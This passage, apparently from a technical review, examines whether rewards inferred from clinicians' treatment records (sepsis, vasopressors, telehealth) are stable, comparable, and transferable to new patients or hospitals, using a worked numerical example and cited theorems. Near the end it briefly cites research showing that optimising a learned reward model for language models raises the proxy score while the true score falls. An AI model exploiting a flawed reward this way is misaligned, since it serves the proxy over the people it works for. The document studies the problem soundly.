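A single fit doesn't show how much the result depends on arbitrary choices. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, treated each cluster as a state, and learned a treatment policy for a fixed reward based on survival. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. An inferred reward that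 uses such states could be just as unstable.

A researcher should refit the reward with different starting points, priors (the weights considered likely before seeing the data) and defensible assumptions. They should report every reward whose score on held-out patients is within the margin of error of the best score.

Resampling the patients measures only part of this uncertainty. Suppose the 80% in the running example came from 100 independent hours of low pressure. The 95% confidence interval would run from 71% to 87%, so under the recovered reward an hour of low pressure would be as bad as 2.3 to 3.2 doses. Changing the assumed discount factor to 0.5 raises this to 6.4 doses, far outside that range.

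### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing the raw values of two rewards is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the values without changing any decision. *STARC* (standardised reward comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a distance that depends on how the two rewards rank policies.

Their first step removes the part of the reward that doesn't affect this ranking, using the method from the section on perfect records. If V is the value function of a reference policy, such as "always watch", under the reward R, the long-run gain from action a is

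c(R)(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)] − V(s)

The second step divides these gains by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares, so that the scale of the reward no longer matters. The third step measures how far apart the two results are. Skalse and Abate halve this figure, which gives a scale from 0 to 1:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖ c(R₁) / ‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂) / ‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

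The bars stand for length. If a reward makes all policies equally good, its gains are all zero and there is nothing to divide.

Under the reward with equal dose penalties, an hour of low pressure is 2.8 times as bad as a dose. Relative to "always watch", one dose gains 2.56 units at low pressure and loses 2.20 at normal pressure. Dividing the pair (2.56, −2.20) by its length, 3.38, gives (0.76, −0.65). For the reward inferred with a simulator in which the drug works only 50% of the time, the pair is (6.15, −2.20), which becomes (0.94, −0.34) when scaled the same way. Half the distance between the two scaled pairs is 0.18.

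The table gives the distances for other refits of the same record. Each refit reproduces the recorded treatment exactly under its own assumptions, but we compute all the distances with the true patient responses and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Assumption changed in the refit | Penalty for an hour of low pressure, in doses | STARC distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0 |
| Clinicians mind a dose half as much at low pressure | 2.1 | 0 |
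| The drug works 50% of the time | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.23 |
| The drug works 20% of the time | −7.6 | 0.91 |

The last reward favours low pressure, and its distance is close to the maximum. The second reward has a distance of 0 because it fits the same softmax policy as the original, with the same transition model and discount factor. It therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the original, so we can't use the distance to determine whether clinicians consider an hour of low pressure as bad as 2.8 doses or 2.1.

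Skalse and colleagues prove that if someone uses R₂ to choose between two policies, the loss under R₁, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The constant can be large enough that a small distance still allows a large loss. The original reward and the reward from the 50% simulator are only 0.18 apart. Under the simulator's reward, for a patient who starts at low pressure, giving the drug in every low-pressure hour and 84% of normal ones is as good as never giving it. Under the original reward, giving the drug this way is 8.3 units worse than never giving it, or 44% of the difference between the best and worst policies. Both rewards have the same best policy, so a hospital that could adopt that policy would lose nothing.

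The distance also depends on the patients used to compute it. Two rewards from the earlier table, with value gaps of 0 and 10, are at distance 0 for the recorded patients but 0.63 for patients whose blood pressure doesn't respond to the drug. A researcher who plans to use a reward on other patients should compute the distance with those patients' responses.

In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random decision problems, one version of the STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores how the environment responds to actions. But estimates from samples can be much too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale without the halving, between two rewards whose true distance was zero. The estimates still put the rewards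 in the right order. With hospital data, it would be sensible to first measure the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, because differences smaller than that could be sampling noise.

### New clinicians, new hospitals

The clinicians who treated a held-out patient usually treated many patients in the fitting data too, so good predictions for that patient can reflect the habits of particular clinicians or the protocol of one unit. When the records identify clinicians, a researcher can leave some clinicians' decisions out of the fitting data and test how well the reward predicts them. If the predictions get much worse, the reward does not describe a goal that all the clinicians pursued in the same way. If the predictions stay good, the clinicians have something in common, but it could just as easily be training or a protocol as a goal.

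Holding out a hospital is a harder test because patients, equipment and charting also differ. The researcher should keep the reward fixed, estimate how patients respond to treatment at the new hospital, and compare the resulting predictions with those of an imitation model trained on the original hospital's records. A failure is hard to interpret because the new clinicians may have the same goals but face different constraints.

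Tan and colleagues tested a reward learned in Boston on 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam records lacked four of the original variables, so they first trained a version of the reward without them, then applied it without refitting. Its correlations with outcomes followed a similar pattern to those in Boston. When they trained new policies on the Amsterdam records, the associations with outcomes were weaker, but the reward designs ranked in the same order. This is better evidence than another Boston sample would give that the reward is associated with good outcomes, but it doesn't show whether Dutch clinicians pursue that reward.

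### What happens when the evidence changes

Plain imitation predicts that clinicians will go on treating as before, whereas a recovered reward can predict how their choices will change when the known effects of a treatment change. Clinicians' response to a new trial result can therefore distinguish between rewards that the old records cannot.

Suppose a trial shows that the vasopressor restores normal pressure 50% of the time, not 70%, and clinicians believe the result. Three rewards that reproduce the old record exactly, and are at STARC distance 0 from one another, lead to different predictions of what clinicians will do next. If clinicians value giving the drug at low pressure for its own sake (a value gap of 0), they will still give it in 80% of low-pressure hours. If they dislike doses equally at low and normal pressure, that share will fall to 49%. If they dislike a dose half as much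 at low pressure as at normal pressure, it will fall to 60%.

To run this test, a researcher would fit the candidate rewards to records from before the trial, write down the predictions, and only then look at later treatment. Other things may have changed in the meantime, such as staffing or the mix of patients. Treatments unrelated to the trial can help reveal such changes.

The result still depends on what clinicians believed. If they doubted the trial, use would fall by less than predicted, and we might wrongly conclude that they liked giving the drug. Surveying clinicians before and after the trial about the effects they expect would help distinguish the two explanations. New guidelines are harder to use than trial results because clinicians may follow a guideline to avoid criticism, whatever they think of the evidence. To protect privacy, the public MIMIC-IV data give only an approximate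 three-year period for each patient, so they could show a slow change in practice but not its timing.

### Asking clinicians whether it looks right

Clinical review is good at finding errors. For example, an intensivist would immediately question the reward from Chang and colleagues' linear model, which favoured higher lactate. Gottesman and colleagues recommend expert review at every stage, including the choice of states and the final policy.

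Reviewers' approval of a recovered reward is much weaker evidence. Researchers often choose a reward's terms with clinicians' help, so the reward will look familiar whatever its weights are. Reviewers also tend to know what clinicians are supposed to want, and a reward can match that without matching what the clinicians in the records did. Few people could tell by looking whether low pressure should count as much as 2.1 doses or 4.9.

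A blind comparison would make the review more informative. Each reviewer would see several rewards, including one with equal weights and one fitted to shuffled treatments, without knowing which was fitted to the real records. If reviewers find the other rewards just as sensible, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it reflects the clinicians' goals.

### What estimated survival can test

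Researchers often support a learned reward by showing that its policy would have saved more patients. They can't give the treatments, so they use **off-policy evaluation**, which estimates the results of a new policy from records of an old one. Importance sampling, the most common approach, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose:

weight of a stay = Π π_new(a | s) / π_clinicians(a | s)

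The product runs over all the decisions in the stay, and the estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes. If the new policy is deterministic, a single mismatch makes a stay's weight zero. In the running example, only about 5% of 24-hour stays that begin at low pressure would fully match a policy that gives the drug whenever pressure is low and never otherwise.

The problem is worse with real data. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test set, but on average only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had nonzero weight.

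One of the estimators they tried ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients whom clinicians had left untreated matched that policy, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* makes a similar argument, and the 2021 study leaves out off-policy evaluation for that reason. Estimating values from a fitted patient model avoids the small sample but has its own bias. In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, this approach gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although preventing every death over stays of the usual length would have been worth only about 50.

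The weights also require an estimate of the clinicians' policy, and *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) notes that the precision of this estimate matters greatly. If clinicians watch in 90% of normal-pressure hours but we estimate 95%, the weight of a patient they watched for 24 such hours would be too small by a factor of 3.7.

Unrecorded information also adds error. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates the worst value a policy could have if patients' responses differ from the recorded ones by up to a chosen factor. In a sepsis simulator, one estimator's result fell from 0.532 with no difference allowed to 0.338 with a factor of four.

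Some researchers instead plot mortality against the difference between the policy's dose and the clinicians' dose. The policy looks good if patients whose treatment was closest to it survived most often. But Gottesman and colleagues found similar U-shaped curves for a random policy and for a policy of never treating, because the sickest patients get the highest doses and die most often.

Tan and colleagues made this comparison more carefully. They adjusted for age, severity and other baseline factors, and also tested a random policy, which showed only weak or inconsistent associations. They didn't test a policy of never treating. Their own policy recommended minimal treatment for less ill patients, so distance from it partly measures how much treatment a patient received. That makes its association with lighter treatment partly automatic. They acknowledge that these associations don't establish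 cause.

Even a perfect estimate of survival under the learned policy would not show whether the inferred reward matches the clinicians' aim. Suppose clinicians kept some patients comfortable even though this shortened their lives. A policy trained on a reward that correctly captured this aim would do worse on survival than one trained on a reward that ignored it. Scoring the policy with the inferred reward would be circular, since the policy was trained to do well on that reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that effectiveness and safety need not improve together, so how we judge the policy depends on which outcome we measure.

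### Goals in notes and stated choices

Many rewards fit the same actions, so other evidence about goals, such as clinical notes, is valuable. Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade discharge summaries and had three clinicians grade 150 of the same summaries as a check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.63 with the grades.

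The clinicians used the same grading scale as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applies the scale well, not that the scale captures clinicians' goals. Tan and colleagues instructed the model to favour a grade of 3, "survived, but with poor outcome", for patients who moved to hospice or comfort care. Treatment that fully respected such a patient's wishes would therefore count against the clinicians. The people who write discharge summaries also know how the stay ended and may describe a doubtful decision in a way that justifies it.

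Researchers can also run a **discrete choice experiment**, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in several respects. Their choices show how they trade one feature against another. For example, clinicians could say whether they would accept 2.5 extra doses at normal pressure to spare a patient one hour of untreated low pressure. Those who think the hour is as bad as 2.8 doses would accept, and those who think it is only as bad as 2.1 would refuse. Because clinicians are told the effect of treatment, their answers don't depend on what they believe about the drug. But hypothetical choices have no consequences, and people may choose differently at the bedside.

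Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024), in *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning for telehealth*, compared inferred preferences with stated ones. They applied maximum-entropy IRL to 1,026 courses of appointments at an immunology clinic in Brisbane. On a scale from −1 to 1, the fitted reward was −0.71 for a video appointment and −0.76 for one in person, a slight preference for video. The stated preferences, from a separate discrete choice experiment, also favoured video.

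The agreement only weakly supports the method. Patients in the records chose whether to attend, but the clinic chose the type of appointment. Clinic experts estimated the transition probabilities, and the reported margins of ±0.01 don't include errors in those estimates. The fitted model also predicted slightly more missed appointments by video (a ratio of 1.02), which contradicts an earlier analysis of the same data. The largest preference for video, a difference of 0.71, was among private patients, and there were only eight of them.

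### Participation and designed rewards

Even if we infer clinicians' goals accurately, they may differ from patients' goals. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a discrete choice experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs. Of six features, patients ranked how they take the drug and how often they take it second and third, while clinicians ranked these two last. Averaging the two groups would hide this disagreement.

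PiPrO represents each case twice, once from the community's point of view and once from the physician's. A shared neural network scores both versions, and a single weight, alpha, combines the scores into one prediction. An alpha of 1 uses only the community's version, and an alpha of 0 uses only the physician's. The method learns alpha from feedback, and the learned value shows how much each group counts in the prediction.

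Templin and colleagues tested PiPrO on 10,000 simulated scenarios with simulated feedback. Alpha, the weight on the community's feedback relative to the physicians', fell when the community's feedback was noisier and rose when the physicians' was more biased. Predictions were most accurate with alpha between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the learned value often went close to 0 or 1 when only one group's feedback was unreliable. In one test with no added noise or bias, it approached 1, which left the physicians with almost no say. PiPrO predicted an outcome such as whether patients take their medication, so the study doesn't show that the method can recover anyone's goals. If a hospital used it, people would still have to decide whether feedback should set the balance between patients and clinicians.

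A language model can also design the reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had one choose important clinical variables and write several candidate reward functions in code. Each candidate rewards movement towards normal physiology, gives less credit for old measurements, and penalises heavy treatment. Xu and colleagues then chose among the candidates using existing records, partly by how closely a patient's total reward tracked survival and organ failure scores.

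They tried this on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, and report importance-sampling scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians' on the three tasks. Such scores can depend on a few dozen unusual patients. The formula for the selection measure, as printed, also gives credit for each step at which a patient's organ failure score stays close to its admission value, so a marked improvement loses as much credit as a marked decline. The method doesn't use clinicians' reasons for their choices. A reward designed this way might lead to good treatment, but it can't be used to confirm what the clinicians in the records were trying to achieve.

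## Using the reward for other patients

A hospital may want to use an inferred reward for patients who respond to treatment differently from those in the records. For these patients, two rewards that explain the records equally well can lead to opposite treatment recommendations.

### A drug that barely works

Suppose some new patients differ from those in the running example in only one way. When their pressure is low, the drug restores it 35% of the time instead of 70%. Pressure recovers 30% of the time without the drug, so the drug now adds only 5 percentage points. The clinicians know this, and their goals haven't changed.

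Take two rewards that fit the original record: the gap-0 reward, under which clinicians like giving the drug at low pressure for its own sake, and the gap-10 reward, under which they dislike giving it but want normal pressure. For either reward, the log-odds of giving the drug at low pressure are

r(low, drug) − r(low, watch) + 0.9 · 0.05 · g

where g is the value gap, V(normal) − V(low), for the new patients.

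Under the gap-0 reward, low and normal pressure are equally good in the long run, so the drug's success rate doesn't matter. The gap stays at 0, the log-odds stay at 1.39, and clinicians still give the drug in 80% of low-pressure hours.

Under the gap-10 reward, the drug's immediate reward at low pressure is 2.21 below that of watching, and we have to work out the new gap. The two value equations are

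V(normal) = 0.9 · [0.9 · V(normal) + 0.1 · V(low)] + 1.90

V(low) = 0.9 · [0.3 · V(normal) + 0.7 · V(low)] − 4.31 + log(1 + odds)

where "odds" means the odds of giving the drug at low pressure. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

g = [6.21 − log(1 + odds)] / 0.46, with odds = exp(−2.21 + 0.045 · g)

If we start from g = 10 and substitute repeatedly, g settles at 13.1. The odds are then 0.197, so clinicians give the drug in about 16% of low-pressure hours.

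The table shows the same calculation for other rewards that fit the original record exactly.

| Value gap in the original patients | How clinicians feel about a dose at low pressure | Predicted use in the new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They like giving it | 80% |
| 3.85 | They don't mind it | 56% |
| 6.90 | They mind it half as much as at normal pressure | 34% |
| 9.95 | They mind it as much as at normal pressure | 17% |
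| 10 | They mind it very slightly more | 16% |

If we assume that clinicians don't enjoy giving the drug, and that they mind it no more at low pressure than at normal pressure, the prediction lies between 17% and 56%. More records of the original patients wouldn't narrow that range.

The choice of reward also affects which treatment is best. For a new patient who starts with low pressure, the gap-0 reward scores treating every low-pressure hour 5.8 units higher than never treating, while the gap-10 reward scores it 6.1 units lower. Each hour of normal pressure took about 1.3 doses in the original patients but takes about 10 in the new ones, far more than the 2.8 doses it is worth under the gap-10 reward.

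### Why no guarantee covers every reward

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the transition model changes in even one state, a reward inferred from the old behaviour may give the wrong best policies in the new setting, whether that behaviour is modelled as softmax or as perfectly optimal (Theorem 52). Two rewards can both fit the old behaviour and yet be at a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible, in the new setting (Theorem 53). The same results hold when the discount factor changes, unless treatment never affects the next state (Theorems 54 and 55).

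The earlier bonus of 3 when the drug works and penalty of 7 when it fails show why the distance can be so large. They have no detectable effect on the original record, but at a 35% success rate they average −3.5 per dose, or +3.5 with the signs reversed. If we multiply both versions by a thousand, they far outweigh everything else in the reward. The two resulting rewards both fit the old record but rank the new policies in almost opposite orders.

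Skalse and Abate use a three-state example to show the effect of changing the discount factor. In a medical version, a patient can go home directly from intensive care or spend one step on an ordinary ward first. If we add 0.9X to the reward for entering the ward and subtract X from the reward for leaving it a step later, the two changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. If the new user's discount factor is 0.8, the total reward for the ward route changes by 0.1X. Since X can be any positive or negative number, it can make either route best.

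### When a small change is safe

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned in one setting does transfer to settings that are similar enough. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it sounds like the opposite, because the two results concern different rewards and different errors.

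Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action. This excludes the bonus and penalty above, which depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 do not apply under this restriction.

The restriction isn't enough, because the value gap can still be any number. With a gap of 1,000, a fall in the drug's success rate from 70% to 69% would cut its use at low pressure from 80% to about 0.2%, while with a gap of −1,000 the same fall would raise its use to 99.9%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule out such cases by limiting the size of rewards. A limit is easy to defend here, because a gap of 1,000 implies a penalty of 359 units for a dose at low pressure and 2.2 for one at normal pressure, but someone still has to choose the limit.

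They also measure error differently. They find the best policy for the learned reward in the new setting, measure how much it loses under the true reward, including the softmax model's bonus for variety, and accept a small loss. Skalse and Abate require the learned reward to give exactly the right best policies, or to be within a small STARC distance of the true reward, which ignores the overall size of the rewards. If the true reward is close to zero everywhere, a learned reward can point in the opposite direction, at a STARC distance of 1, and still lead to almost no loss. The two papers agree on exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that, without further restrictions, a reward learned in one setting can't transfer exactly to every nearby setting.

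They use **principal angles** to measure how similar two settings are. In the running example, if we ignore the harmless constant, the rewards that fit the record lie along a straight line, and changing the value gap moves the reward along it. A different success rate gives a line in a different direction. The angle between the lines is about 0.4 degrees for success rates of 70% and 69%, and about 18 degrees for 70% and 35%. With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces with several angles between them. The guaranteed loss grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle, and with the square of the greatest distance between two allowed rewards.

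Restricting the reward further, so that it depends only on the state, can remove the problem. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) show in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one setting can then fix the reward up to a constant, if the clinicians' policy links the states well enough. They argue that large problems nearly always meet this condition, but they assume that the transition probabilities are random. Hospital data can easily break that assumption. For example, if the state includes sex, no patient moves between the male and female states, and the condition fails. A state-only reward also can't fit clinicians who avoid unnecessary doses.

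### Learning from two settings

If the same clinicians also treat the less responsive patients, their treatment decisions can show which reward is right. The clinicians would give the drug in 80% of low-pressure hours under the gap-0 reward and 16% under the gap-10 reward, so a few dozen hours would be enough to distinguish the two.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 2, which covers two groups of softmax decision-makers with different transition models or discount factors. If the settings differ enough, at most one shared reward fits both groups' records, up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a test for whether they differ enough. The test combines the two transition models and discount factors into one matrix, whose rank (the number of independent columns) must be one less than twice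 the number of states.

Two rewards can be hard to tell apart from real data even when the rank condition holds. Success rates of 70% and 69% satisfy the condition, because any difference is enough. But in the 69% group, the gap-0 reward predicts drug use of 80.0% and the gap-10 reward predicts 79.1%. Even if we knew everything about the 70% group exactly, we would need about 15,000 low-pressure hours from the 69% group to distinguish the two rewards reliably.

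Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case in which passing the test is of no practical use. Their experts prefer one of two states, but in both settings their actions barely affect which state comes next, so they choose almost at random. The reversed reward, which favours the other state, therefore fits their behaviour nearly as well. In a new setting where actions do matter, someone following the reversed reward would leave the state the experts prefer 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the expert (calculated from the paper's numbers).

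They therefore replace the rank condition with the second-smallest principal angle. (The smallest is always zero, because of the harmless constant.) If the two lines cross at a wide angle, a small error in either one hardly moves the crossing point, but if they are almost parallel it can move a long way. Their Theorem 3.10 says that a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal transfers to any other setting, with a loss proportional to

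(error in the fit) / sin²(angle / 2)

The fit would have to be about 2,500 times as accurate to get the same guarantee from the 70% and 69% groups as from the 70% and 35% groups. In their simulations, agents crossed a grid in winds from different directions, and rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the settings differ more.

The guarantee is of little use for estimating how much data a hospital would need. Even if every reward in the running example lay between −1 and 1, the multiplier on the fitting error would exceed 10¹⁷ for the 70% and 35% groups. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants are worst-case and tend to be large. The guarantee also weakens as experts become more consistent, because clinicians who almost never take the worse action reveal little about how much worse they think it is.

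Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also invalidate the rank test. The multiple-experts paper gives a rule for when the test remains valid. In the running example, the rule requires estimates accurate to about 4 percentage points when the success rates are 70% and 35%, but to about 0.1 points when they are 70% and 69%.

### Whether medicine supplies a second setting

The theorems require patients' responses to treatment to differ while clinicians' goals stay the same. Responses do differ between hospitals, between patient groups and when new drugs are introduced, but the records can only weakly test whether the goals stay the same.

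Suppose the drug works 70% of the time at hospital A and 35% at hospital B. Clinicians at A think an hour of low pressure is as bad as 2.8 doses, while clinicians at B think it is as bad as 10 and would give the drug in 48% of low-pressure hours. If we wrongly assume that both groups have the same goals, we can still find one reward that fits both hospitals perfectly. Under that reward, an hour of low pressure is only as bad as 1.7 doses given at normal pressure, which is lower than the true figure at either hospital, and a dose given at low pressure is only a fifth as bad as one given at normal pressure.

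We could detect a difference in goals here only from hours at normal pressure, when the drug has no effect at either hospital. In those hours, clinicians with the same goals and the same temperature would use the drug equally often. If one hospital gave it in 10% of those hours and the other in 5%, no shared reward would fit both hospitals.

Clinicians also have to know that the patients respond differently. If the clinicians at hospital B couldn't tell that the drug rarely worked, they would keep giving it in 80% of low-pressure hours. Combining the two records would then produce the gap-0 reward, and we would conclude that clinicians like giving the drug.

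Comparing two patient groups treated by the same clinicians removes differences between staff, but patients who respond poorly to a drug may also be older or frailer, and clinicians may have different aims for them. Comparing the same clinicians before and after a change in their environment may be better. The multiple-experts paper notes that its results also apply to one expert whose environment changes while the reward stays fixed. For example, if a hospital switched to a weaker formulation of the same drug, we could compare the same clinicians' decisions before and after the switch, as long as they knew about it and little else changed.

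Applying the reward to a completely new drug is harder. A reward with a separate number for each state and treatment has no number for a treatment that didn't exist when the records were made. We could use a reward built from general features, such as a penalty for each dose, but we would have to assume that clinicians mind a dose of the new drug as much as a dose of the old one.

Some parts of the reward cannot be identified, however many settings we observe. The multiple-experts paper proves this for any variable that evolves independently of treatment and of the other variables, such as the time of day. We cannot learn from treatment records whether clinicians prefer one time of day to another. This doesn't matter while nobody can influence the variable, but it would matter if a new drug could affect a disease that none of the recorded treatments changed.

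### Choosing which settings to observe

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which settings a researcher should observe when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their method first observes the expert in each available setting in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it repeatedly picks the setting that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

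They prove that the transfer error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The long-run rate doesn't depend on how many settings are available. For a setting outside the list, a further error may remain however much data is collected, because some parts of the reward may affect behaviour there but not in any listed setting.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the method without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the non-goal squares. In randomly generated problems with very unequal settings, this version's worst loss in 1,000 new settings was 0.126, compared with 0.196 for cycling and 0.244 for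 learning from a single setting.

The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the researcher knows the temperature and can choose any setting on the list. A wrong temperature adds error. The experiments used simulated experts who followed the softmax model exactly, in problems with at most 49 states.

Researchers can choose which hospitals' data to request, although a hospital can't give patients an untreatable illness just to see how clinicians respond. Villin and colleagues describe a version that selects all the settings in advance. Researchers could also have clinicians treat virtual patients in simulations where the drug's effect changes between sessions. They could then choose the settings freely, but they would still have to estimate the temperature and check whether clinicians treat real patients the same way.

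### Predictions that don't need the reward

Sometimes every reward that fits the record gives the same prediction, so we don't need to know which one is right. Economists have studied when this happens in models of people making a series of choices. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a general method for working out which predictions about a changed situation the data determine, even when they don't determine people's rewards.

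A known increase in the penalty for an action is a simple case. Suppose a new rule adds 2.20 units to the penalty for each dose, which doubles the penalty that the record determines for a dose at normal pressure, and patients respond as before. Under every reward that fits the original record, drug use falls from 80% to 47% at low pressure and from 10% to about 1% at normal pressure. These rewards differ only by terms that cancel over a stay, and the terms still cancel when the same penalty is added to each reward. The same reasoning applies when a treatment is removed, for example during a shortage.

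The cancellation depends on how patients respond, so it fails for the less responsive patients. We can therefore predict the effect of a burdensome rule from the existing record, but not the effect of a weaker drug.

With records from several settings, we can sometimes predict behaviour in another one without identifying the reward. The multiple-experts paper shows that this works exactly when we would learn nothing more about the reward by observing an expert in the new setting. In one simulation, a firm decided how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Observing it in two settings with different amounts of variation didn't identify its reward, because the firm couldn't influence the variation, but it was enough to predict the firm's choices in a third setting with much more variation. In another, an agent crossed a grid in a wind it couldn't control, and observing experts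 under four wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other.

### Pushing a reward past its records

Even for the original patients, choosing treatments by searching for the highest total reward tends to favour rarely used treatments whose benefits are overestimated, as also happens with fitted Q-iteration.

Suppose clinicians tried 20 treatments for low pressure besides the usual drug, only 10 times each, and each one works half the time. By chance, the highest recorded success rate among the 20 would be about 79% on average, and about two times in three at least one would seem better than the usual drug, with its 70% success rate. If clinicians had used each treatment 1,000 times, the highest rate would be only about 53% on average.

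The form of the reward determines whether this misleads the program. A reward with a separate number for each state and treatment offsets the error. The fit assumes that clinicians knew the treatment worked 79% of the time and still avoided it, so it attributes their choice to a dislike of the treatment. A reward with one penalty for any dose and one for low pressure can't make that adjustment, so the program would choose the treatment that had done well by chance.

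The reward may also be wrong in situations that clinicians rarely allowed. The additive reward that Chang and colleagues fitted rose again at a systolic pressure of about 200. A program that imitates clinicians would seldom bring a patient to that pressure, but one that maximises this reward might, because doing so can increase the reward. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in language models. They trained reward models to imitate a reference reward and then maximised the learned rewards. The reference score rose at first and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

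Hospitals can reduce this risk by allowing only treatments that clinicians often used for similar patients. They can also look for a policy that does well under every reward that fits the records. But neither method can determine whether to treat low pressure in the less responsive patients, because treating it loses 6.1 units under one reward and leaving it untreated forgoes a gain of 5.8 units under the other.

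### Evidence from use in patients

The clinical studies by Yu, Lee, Chang, Tan, Perera and their colleagues tested learned rewards on existing records or in simulations. None used a reward to choose treatment for a new patient, so their results can't show whether patients would benefit.

In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a prospective trial in which a reinforcement learning system recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls in hospital under ordinary care. The researchers had also specified the system's goal, glucose control, so the trial didn't test a reward inferred from clinicians' choices.

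A hospital could start by testing an inferred reward silently, recording its predictions for the less responsive patients while clinicians treat them without seeing those predictions. In 50 low-pressure hours, the gap-0 reward predicts about 40 doses and the gap-10 reward about 8, so a small study could rule out at least one of them. The study would test whether the reward describes what clinicians do, but not whether following it helps patients.

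To find out whether a program using the learned reward helps other patients, researchers would need a randomised trial with outcomes chosen independently of the reward, such as survival, kidney damage and whether care followed the patient's wishes. Clinicians would have to be free to overrule the program, and the trial should record their reasons. If they often refused a recommendation because a patient was bleeding or had asked for comfort care, those reasons would suggest that information or goals had been left out of the reward.
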